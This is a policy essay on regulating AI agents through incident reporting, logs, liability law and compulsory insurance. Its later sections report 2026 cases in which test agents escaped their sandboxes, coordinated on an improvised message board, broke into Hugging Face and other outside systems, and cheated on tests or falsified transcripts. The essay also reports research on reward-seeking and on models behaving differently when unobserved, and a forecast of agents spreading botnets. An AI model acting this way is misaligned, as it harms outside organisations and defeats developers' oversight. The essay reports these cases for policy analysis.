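In May 2026, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software for programmers, and the site froze new registrations for four days, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Independent security researchers made OpenAI's role public in September. A Commission spokesman then confirmed that OpenAI had never filed a formal report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for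 harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

OpenAI had reported a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, but not a less serious case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Euractiv infers that the company interprets the reporting duty narrowly, and the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

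This resembles the hospitals' failure to report problems with morcellators. When the company that caused an incident also decides whether it counts, borderline cases go unreported, and those are often the ones that would reveal a pattern. NHTSA avoids most of this problem by defining a reportable crash with facts that need no interpretation, such as an inflated airbag. A rule for agents could require a report whenever an agent uses a system that its operator had no permission to enter, even if no one was harmed.

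The AI Office's first formal requests to developers covered monitoring after release, according to Soares. The office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI has announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

### California and the White House Accord

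California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a violation. The break-in at RubyGems injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it involved that kind of deception.

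The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, the government's AI task force also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

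The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal team to monitor its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

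These steps are useful, and the companies could take them much faster than Congress could pass a law. But a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Stan adds that the promises remain voluntary. They also cover only developers and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the vendor that turned a model into a purchasing agent has made no such promises.

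### Privacy

A full log of the purchasing agent's work would contain suppliers' bank details, employees' emails and the highest price the manufacturer would pay. A log of a personal agent could contain someone's medical appointments and private letters. Shi and DiFranzo cite research showing that records kept for accountability can change how people work and make them feel watched. The sociologist Karen Levy found this among truckers, whose employers used data from logging systems to press them to keep driving.

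In 2011, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier American rule on electronic logging devices in trucks because the regulator had not addressed the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The later rule prohibits such harassment and limits the precision of the recorded location to about a mile during work and about ten miles during private use of the truck. The same court upheld this rule in 2016.

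Agent logs could follow this example. The manufacturer could keep the full record and send the regulator only the agent's version, the kind of action and the size of the loss. The regulator could ask for more after a serious incident. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of one record for developers, auditors, users and outsiders, linked by the same action number. A rejected job applicant would see the decision about her and who is responsible for it, but not the other applicants' files. Some of the conflict would remain, because an investigator sometimes needs the exact email that misled an agent, and somebody has to keep that email.

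### Too much data

Reading logs costs much more than storing them. Suppose ten thousand purchasing agents each take 500 steps a day, producing five million log entries, ten of them harmful. A checking program that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day, or about 5,600 for every harmful entry it catches. If the harmful steps are all payments, and payments make up 2% of the entries, checking only payments cuts the false alarms to about 1,000 a day. That is still a lot of work, but a vendor could divide it among its customers. If each customer runs one agent, each would have about one alarm to review every ten days.

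Regulators are also tempted to reduce the data, and they can go too far. To save effort on familiar problems, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. In 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that MAUDE held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. Surgeons who searched MAUDE would have thought the staplers very reliable. The FDA ended the programme and published the old reports that year.

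Summary reports are reasonable if the totals remain public. A vendor could report each overpayment above a set sum individually and send a monthly count of the rest by version.

### Reports that nobody acts on

A regulator may also receive good information and do nothing. Nearly three years passed between the Australian registry's warning about the ASR hip and the worldwide recall. Companies could likewise record what their agents do and fail to act on it. Of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions. Only six clearly showed where a person or rule could stop the agent, four described an independent check of the result, and one described how an affected person could challenge it. These figures cover only what the documents made public, so they may miss controls that companies keep private.

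The best answer is to decide in advance what action a given number of reports will trigger. For example, once ten customers report overpayments by the same version of an agent, the vendor could have five working days to explain them or stop that version from making payments without approval. A false alarm would take up some of a manager's time at the vendor. Publishing the reports also helps, because journalists, insurers and competitors may act on them when the regulator does not.

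The AI Act partly follows this approach. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include a recall. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act sets no such duty for incidents involving general-purpose models and leaves any response to the Commission's discretion.

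## Liability and compulsory insurance

If a regulator fails to act on reports that an AI agent is overpaying, an insurer may act instead, because it could have to cover later overpayments. A court, statute or contract determines which company bears the loss when an agent does harm. That company then buys insurance, and the insurer charges more if the agent looks risky. The insurer can also require safeguards as a condition of cover, such as a log of every payment and a manager's approval for large ones.

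Insurance could reach agents already in use fairly quickly, because most business policies last a year. A new law may exempt old agents, but an insurer can ask for the same safeguards on old and new agents alike at the next renewal.

Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent for using insurance to improve safety. As malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for cover. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though insurance explains only part of the fall because medicine was also improving in other ways. The report's lead author also works for the Artificial Intelligence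 Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents.

### A discount that pays for logging

As an example with invented figures, suppose a small vendor has sold its purchasing agent to a thousand companies, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the agent will cause losses of $50 million. For $60,000 a year, the vendor could add logs and a daily check that would catch half of such faults in time, cutting the chance to 0.5%. Expected losses would fall by $250,000 a year, so the logs and the check are well worth their cost.

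Whether the vendor buys them depends on how much of the $50 million it and its insurer would have to pay.

| Vendor's position | Most that it and its insurer could pay | Yearly saving from logging | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, no insurance | $50 million | $250,000 | +$190,000 |
| Owns $2 million, no insurance | $2 million | $10,000 | −$50,000 |
| Owns $2 million, $5 million of cover | $7 million | $35,000 | −$25,000 |
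| Owns $2 million, $48 million of cover | $50 million | $250,000 | +$190,000 |

The uninsured small vendor would go bankrupt after a loss of $2 million or $50 million alike, so it has little reason to prevent the larger one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If logging cuts the chance of a loss from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub> and costs *k* a year, and *M* is the most that the vendor and its insurer could pay, logging saves the vendor money only when:

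(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*M* > *k*

Here *M* would have to exceed $12 million. A law that required only $5 million of cover would therefore raise the vendor's costs without leading it to add any logs.

Before the insurer's own expenses, a fair premium for $48 million of cover would be $480,000 without logging and $240,000 with it. Real discounts are smaller. Trout and colleagues put them at up to 25% for good cybersecurity and about 40% for the safest nuclear plants. Even a 25% discount would save this vendor $120,000, twice the cost of the logs, but the insurer would offer it only if it could tell that the logs work.

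### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

In the United States, people harmed by a company's carelessness can usually sue it under tort law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that tort law almost certainly applies already to leading AI developers for at least some harms. But the manufacturer's overpayments are a purely financial loss, and American courts generally leave such losses to the contract between the companies.

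*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes contracts that favour AI developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a vendor had paid OpenAI $100,000 in that period and a fault in the model cost the vendor's own customers $50 million, the vendor could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. If the vendor's contracts have a similar limit, most of the loss stays with its customers, which had the least chance of preventing it.

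Outsiders harmed by an AI agent don't have a contract with its developer. Hugging Face had none with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a stronger claim. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective, which gives vendors a good reason to keep logs.

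A vendor can also be liable after the sale for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to supply a necessary security update, as long as the software is still under its control. A substantially modified product counts as new, so an old hosted agent can come under the directive when its vendor changes it enough.

The directive leaves out most of the harm that business agents are likely to do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. A purely financial loss doesn't count, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. The manufacturer therefore can't recover its overpayments under the directive, and an applicant wrongly rejected by its hiring agent can't claim either. Free and open-source software is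 exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a vendor that builds it into a paid product is liable for that product. The directive doesn't require anyone to buy insurance.

A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI systems under national law, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Allen cites the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the new Product Liability Directive keeps the limits that made the 1985 original largely ineffective.

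### Silent cover and exclusions

Many business policies neither promise to cover losses from AI nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is of this kind, and say that insurers have mostly not charged for it. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. That suspicion is reasonable, since AIUC sells such policies, but the wording of existing policies is unclear.

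A fraudster might hide an instruction in a price quote, causing a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent to send $80,000 to the wrong account. The manufacturer's crime policy might cover losses when a fraudster deceives an employee, but an agent isn't an employee. The manufacturer's cyber policy might cover unauthorised access to a computer system, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as unsettled whether tricking an AI system with hidden text counts as such access.

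Insurers have started to settle the matter by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many insurers use, wrote all three. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what they remove:

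- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another removes bodily injury and property damage from policies on a company's products and finished work.

None of these affects the carton overpayments, because general liability insurance doesn't cover a company's own overspending. But if the agent wrongly told other suppliers that a carton maker was bankrupt, the manufacturer could have to pay for the resulting lawsuit itself.

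Some insurers have gone further, including W.R. Berkley, whose wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a manufacturer could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 insurers have filed such requests, according to Allen. ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents. The filing and approval figures don't show how many insurers apply the exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply the one it sought.

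Brokers have objected to broad AI exclusions. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that in many cases nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If a dishonest supplier, a careless clerk and an AI purchasing agent all contributed to an overpayment, an AI exclusion could lead to years of litigation.

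### Specialist cover

A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. Armilla covers false output and poor performance up to $25 million. AIUC covers up to $50 million, but only for agents that meet its standard and pass outside tests every quarter. AIUC's policy comes closest to using insurance as oversight, because a vendor that stops maintaining its safeguards could lose its certificate and then its cover.

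Customers of AI services may find it harder to buy insurance. AXA XL, for instance, added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. Allen explains that an insurer can inspect a company's own model much more easily than one the company rents.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type rather than leaving or entering the market. Some focus on declining accuracy, others on false statements, copyright or fraud using faked video. The researchers relied on public descriptions, often marketing material, so a policy that advertises cover for an agent's errors may still not pay a particular claim.

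### Allen's case against regulation by withdrawal

Allen argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI in American business. Customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so many companies treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do. Insurers once used this power to make technology safer, for example by helping to create fire codes. With AI, most insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards work, so they refuse cover instead of setting conditions for it. Allen calls this regulating by withdrawal, and points out that no elected official chose it.

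He is right that an exclusion sets no standard of safety, but he probably overstates its effect on adoption. Trout and colleagues estimate that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of the economy's losses from cyberattacks, yet companies still use computers. A manufacturer that depends on its purchasing agent may keep it and bear the risk. The agent would then keep running without an insurer, the only party that might have insisted on logs.

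Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber risks. Allen replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to develop, and that three of his four proposals would make the AI market arrive sooner. The fourth, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, would cost nothing if Abraham and Sharkey are right, because it would never be used.

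| Allen's proposal | Precedent | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national database of AI incidents, with compulsory reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure | Confidential reports of near misses in aviation | Insurers don't know how often AI fails or what failures cost | Companies may still hide incidents that could lead to lawsuits |
| A group of state and federal officials to review exclusions and make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI | Lloyd's of London's instructions on cyber cover from 2019 | Silent cover and overly broad exclusions | Some insurers will respond by excluding AI |
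| A federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which Congress would prepare now and introduce later | The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power | Losses too large for private insurers | Companies may take more risks if taxpayers bear the worst losses |
| Licensed private organisations that check AI systems against agreed standards | The SAFETY Act of 2002 for anti-terrorism technology | Insurers can't see how customers use AI | Developers choose and pay the organisations that check them |

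The database should come first, as Allen says, because the other proposals depend on its data. It would also be cheap.

The fourth proposal is the most doubtful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares these organisations to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when customers shopped around for a favourable rating. Allen answers that the state would license them, and that bills in two states would bar their staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. Those rules would help, but the developer would still choose and pay the organisation that checks it. Ohio's bill would also presume that a verified system's maker isn't liable, unless there is clear evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. A vendor that was only careless might then escape liability, and its insurer would have less reason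 to demand logs. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored Allen's report.

### The case for compulsory cover

Cristian Trout, the AIUC report's lead author, argued for compulsory insurance before he joined the company. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) covers accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the model's developer, which would be liable even if it had not been careless. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own funds, and it would have to carry insurance.

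One of his reasons for making insurance compulsory is the judgment-proof problem. Another is that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium replaces a remote cost they would rather ignore with a definite one today. Compulsory insurance also stops the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with the worst risks.

Weil's approach, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is to make developers pay for catastrophes through smaller accidents. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer and perhaps destroyed the courts. If such a catastrophe has a yearly probability *p* and would cost *C*, and a smaller accident of the same kind has a yearly probability *q*, a court could add punitive damages to each smaller accident of:

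*pC* / *q*

Suppose a developer's model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a 1% chance of a related accident that causes $1 million of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million a year. Dividing that by the 1% chance of the smaller accident gives punitive damages of $100 million. Weil would also require insurance, with higher minimum coverage for more dangerous models.

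The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows *p* even roughly. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, whereas here they would be a hundred times the harm. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. Insurers would probably dislike the change since, as Trout and colleagues note, limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure.

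An insurance requirement that is too loose could do little good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours one that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the main developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It opposes letting a developer meet the requirement with an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because no outsider's money would then be at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered such subsidiaries. OpenAI's cover for new AI risks was reportedly limited to about $300 million in 2025.

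Big developers can survive losses that would ruin a small vendor. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The risk of bankruptcy is therefore a stronger argument for compulsory insurance against catastrophes at big developers and against ordinary losses at small vendors. Trout's requirement deals only with catastrophes. The purchasing agent's vendor would need a separate rule, more like compulsory car insurance, which Massachusetts introduced in 1927. Banks could enforce it by asking for proof of insurance before they let an agent make payments. This check would also apply to some companies that run downloaded models and so have no vendor to insure them.

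### The nuclear precedent

Both Trout and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio use nuclear power as their model for compulsory insurance. Private insurers would not cover the first American commercial reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It has since extended the act to 2065.

Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion across some 95 reactors. (Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, which seems to predate the 2023 adjustment for inflation.) *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, and that Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims beyond that. European arrangements are much smaller.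 According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

Sharing the cost of an accident gives each reactor owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body and an insurance mutual that required its members to join that body. When one company's managers ignored warnings, the inspectors went to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

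This might work for the handful of companies that develop the leading models, but it would be much harder to extend to everyone who uses them. Allen contrasts about a hundred reactors in known places, all under one regulator, with millions of business systems that rely on a few models and have no regulator in common. It is also easier to establish that a reactor has had an accident than that an AI model has had one. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war.

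### Whether insurers can price the losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents change too fast for that. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Past losses also vary enormously, from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid because of its chatbot to Anthropic's settlement.

Some evidence suggests that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use. AIUC estimates that between 2023 and 2025 reported incidents doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, which would mean that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. But AIUC admits that the data are noisy, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive.

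Insurers can partly make up for a lack of past claims with test results. But even a purchasing agent that rejects every padded quote in a test may accept some in use, so the insurer has to charge for its uncertainty as well as for the expected loss. Nuclear insurers also had little data, yet their estimate of one serious accident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation proved roughly right, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one in 20,000. But those insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors don't change as often as AI agents, which can get a new model every few months.

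### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance is cheap when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies use purchasing agents and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year (invented figures). The insurer can expect about 100 claims, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, more than 130 claims would be very unusual, so an insurer that can pay $13 million is fairly safe.

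If all the agents share a model and fail together, the expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. It must have access to that money throughout the year. If investors want 8% for putting it at risk, the cover costs another $80 million, eight times the expected loss.

The real market is closer to the second case than insurers would like, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only really new limit on insuring AI. Insurers currently respond by setting low coverage limits or excluding losses that begin with the model's developer. A vendor can then be insured for its own mistakes but not for a model fault that affects every customer at once. To apply such an exclusion fairly, the insurer needs logs that show whether the model or the vendor's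 program caused the loss.

### Whether insurers can judge safeguards

Cyber insurance offers mixed evidence on whether insurers make their customers more careful. In a 2025 study of its lessons for AI, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and coverage, asked shallow questions about security, and were inconsistent in holding customers to their answers. They may also have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

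Trout and colleagues are more positive. The best-performing quarter of American cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market does, and the gap between the best and worst widened during the 2020 ransomware surge. In a German survey, insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. But good insurers may simply pick careful customers, and careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. Neither comparison shows that a particular company became safer after it bought a policy.

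Insurers eventually agreed on some minimum protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread that protection much earlier if competition for customers had not weakened their bargaining position. An insurer of AI purchasing agents may likewise hesitate to demand logs if a rival will cover the same vendor without them.

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, gives several reasons why insurance can fail to reduce risk. Monitoring customers is expensive, and checks and discounts only partly offset the carelessness that insurance encourages. An insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop its competitors from using the results. Insurers sometimes even help customers avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. Trout and colleagues concede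 that companies may hide what they learn from an accident because a plaintiff could use it against them.

Trout argues that compulsory cover from a single pool removes the competition behind many of these problems. That is plausible for a few large developers, but it doesn't help with vendors of ordinary business agents, who can choose among many insurers. For these vendors, a regulator would probably have to set minimum safeguards and leave insurers to reward those who exceed them.

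### Losses too large to insure

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. Governments end up bearing much of any larger loss, whether or not they have planned for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until the US government stepped in. If insurers similarly stopped covering AI agents after a disaster, that could push thousands of companies to switch off their agents in the same week.

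Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. It can recover much of the money later through a surcharge on premiums. Trout and colleagues warn that the scheme works as a subsidy and may encourage carelessness. Allen therefore prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first.

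Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy only the terrorism insurance programme's annual data call. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of them respond. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

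In an AI version of the exercise, insurers might estimate their losses if a popular model made every purchasing agent that uses it overpay for a month before anyone noticed. Many insurers couldn't do this today because they don't know which of their customers use which model. Making them find out would be enough to justify the exercise. Carpenter and colleagues accept that a real AI disaster might spread much further than any scenario the Treasury described, but Congress could still use the estimates to design Allen's backstop without waiting for data from a catastrophe.

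## Whether these precedents hold for more capable agents

Carmakers, software companies and medical device makers have released imperfect products and corrected many of the faults later. Their record suggests that AI companies could do the same with agents, but this argument assumes that agents resemble the older products in five ways.

| Assumption | Example from the precedents | What works badly if it is false |
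|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the product does not change how it behaves | A weak airbag explodes as readily in a laboratory as in a car | Testing and monitoring |
| Someone can find the copies | Honda knew which model years had the most dangerous airbags | Recall and patching |
| Failures appear gradually and locally | All-metal hips failed one patient at a time, over years | Monitoring and insurance |
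| The maker can build a fix | Microsoft patched the flaw behind WannaCry eight weeks before the attack | Repair |
| Users can manage without the product in the meantime | Galaxy Note 7 owners could buy another phone | Recall and suspension |

If all five hold, somebody notices each fault while it is small, the maker corrects it, and the total harm stays limited. These conditions never held perfectly. For instance, nobody could find every copy of Log4j. Gardhouse and colleagues see related assumptions in the EU AI Act: a system has clear boundaries at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and each party's role is clear. They consider these assumptions workable for many conventional AI systems but brittle for agents.

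### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages on an improvised board, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

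The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, during a training run. One OpenAI team saw signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day. It quarantined the research model and paused some training. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

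OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. In the one with the most serious impact, four runs of the same test reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

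In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's tests. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular said it told the developers in late July, and that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September. Google contacted the three companies and worked with Irregular to change the tests. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google found no damage and did not consider the behaviour to be misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The model had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

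| Incident | Start | When the developer learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, leading to the Hugging Face break-in | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days |
| Anthropic, first three found | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic, fourth found | January | August | About seven months |
| Google | May | Late July | Two to three months |

Tests like these are a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent will misbehave, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic left out safeguards that their customers' agents normally have. The incidents are much better evidence of how long developers can take to notice misbehavior.

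### Agents under inspection

At least one earlier product behaved differently under inspection. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully used the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015. Its engineers had deliberately programmed this behaviour, so investigators could look for it in the code. In an AI model, similar behaviour could arise from training without anyone intending it.

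Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program or another model) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking as a possible side effect. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training were more likely to do what the grader favoured.

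If a released model had this tendency, it might behave better for an inspector who resembled a grader than for a customer. The study doesn't show how common that is, because the training run included no safety training and the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs. But it gives a plausible reason good test results might not carry over to ordinary use.

Anthropic reports in a later assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When questioned afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated.

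Inspection still works well for today's purchasing agent if the inspector uses records that the agent cannot change, such as the bank's list of payments. This is like measuring a car's emissions on the road. For a more capable agent, however, records of real use arrive only after it has had a chance to do serious damage. As a developer becomes less able to trust its tests, it has to learn more from real use, and failures there matter more.

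### Finding the copies of a more capable agent

Hosted models are easier to find than almost any earlier product. OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but the research model apparently never left OpenAI, so the company could stop the agents by ending the test runs. Anthropic said that none of its models had copied itself outside the company in the three incidents it first disclosed.

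Downloaded models lack this advantage, and the fact that they are less capable than hosted models may not offer protection for long. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as its agents.

More capable agents could also copy a hosted model to places where its developer can't find it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer could stop the agents by switching off the model only if they still depended on the hosted version. If they had copied the model or installed other software, somebody would have to clean the hijacked machines one by one, as owners did after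 the Exchange break-ins.

Amodei's dates are a forecast, and the incidents of 2026 were far below that scale. But the possibility weakens the case for relying only on a central off switch. The switch is most useful before an agent gains control of other computers, so delays in detection matter more.

### How gradually failures appear

OpenAI's incident developed gradually at first. Agents gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May and administrator access to an internal service on 26 June. They caused an outage on 4 July and broke into Hugging Face a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and the people who saw them did not connect them.

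The last stage was much faster. OpenAI's agents created the main message board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack. The European Commission normally gives a developer ten working days to respond before a recall, which is longer than the attack lasted.

Speed matters because harm that grows punishes delay far more than steady harm does. If an agent causes harm *h* a day, the total after *T* days is *hT*. If the daily harm starts at *h* and doubles every *D* days, the total is:

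*hD*(2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup> − 1) / ln 2

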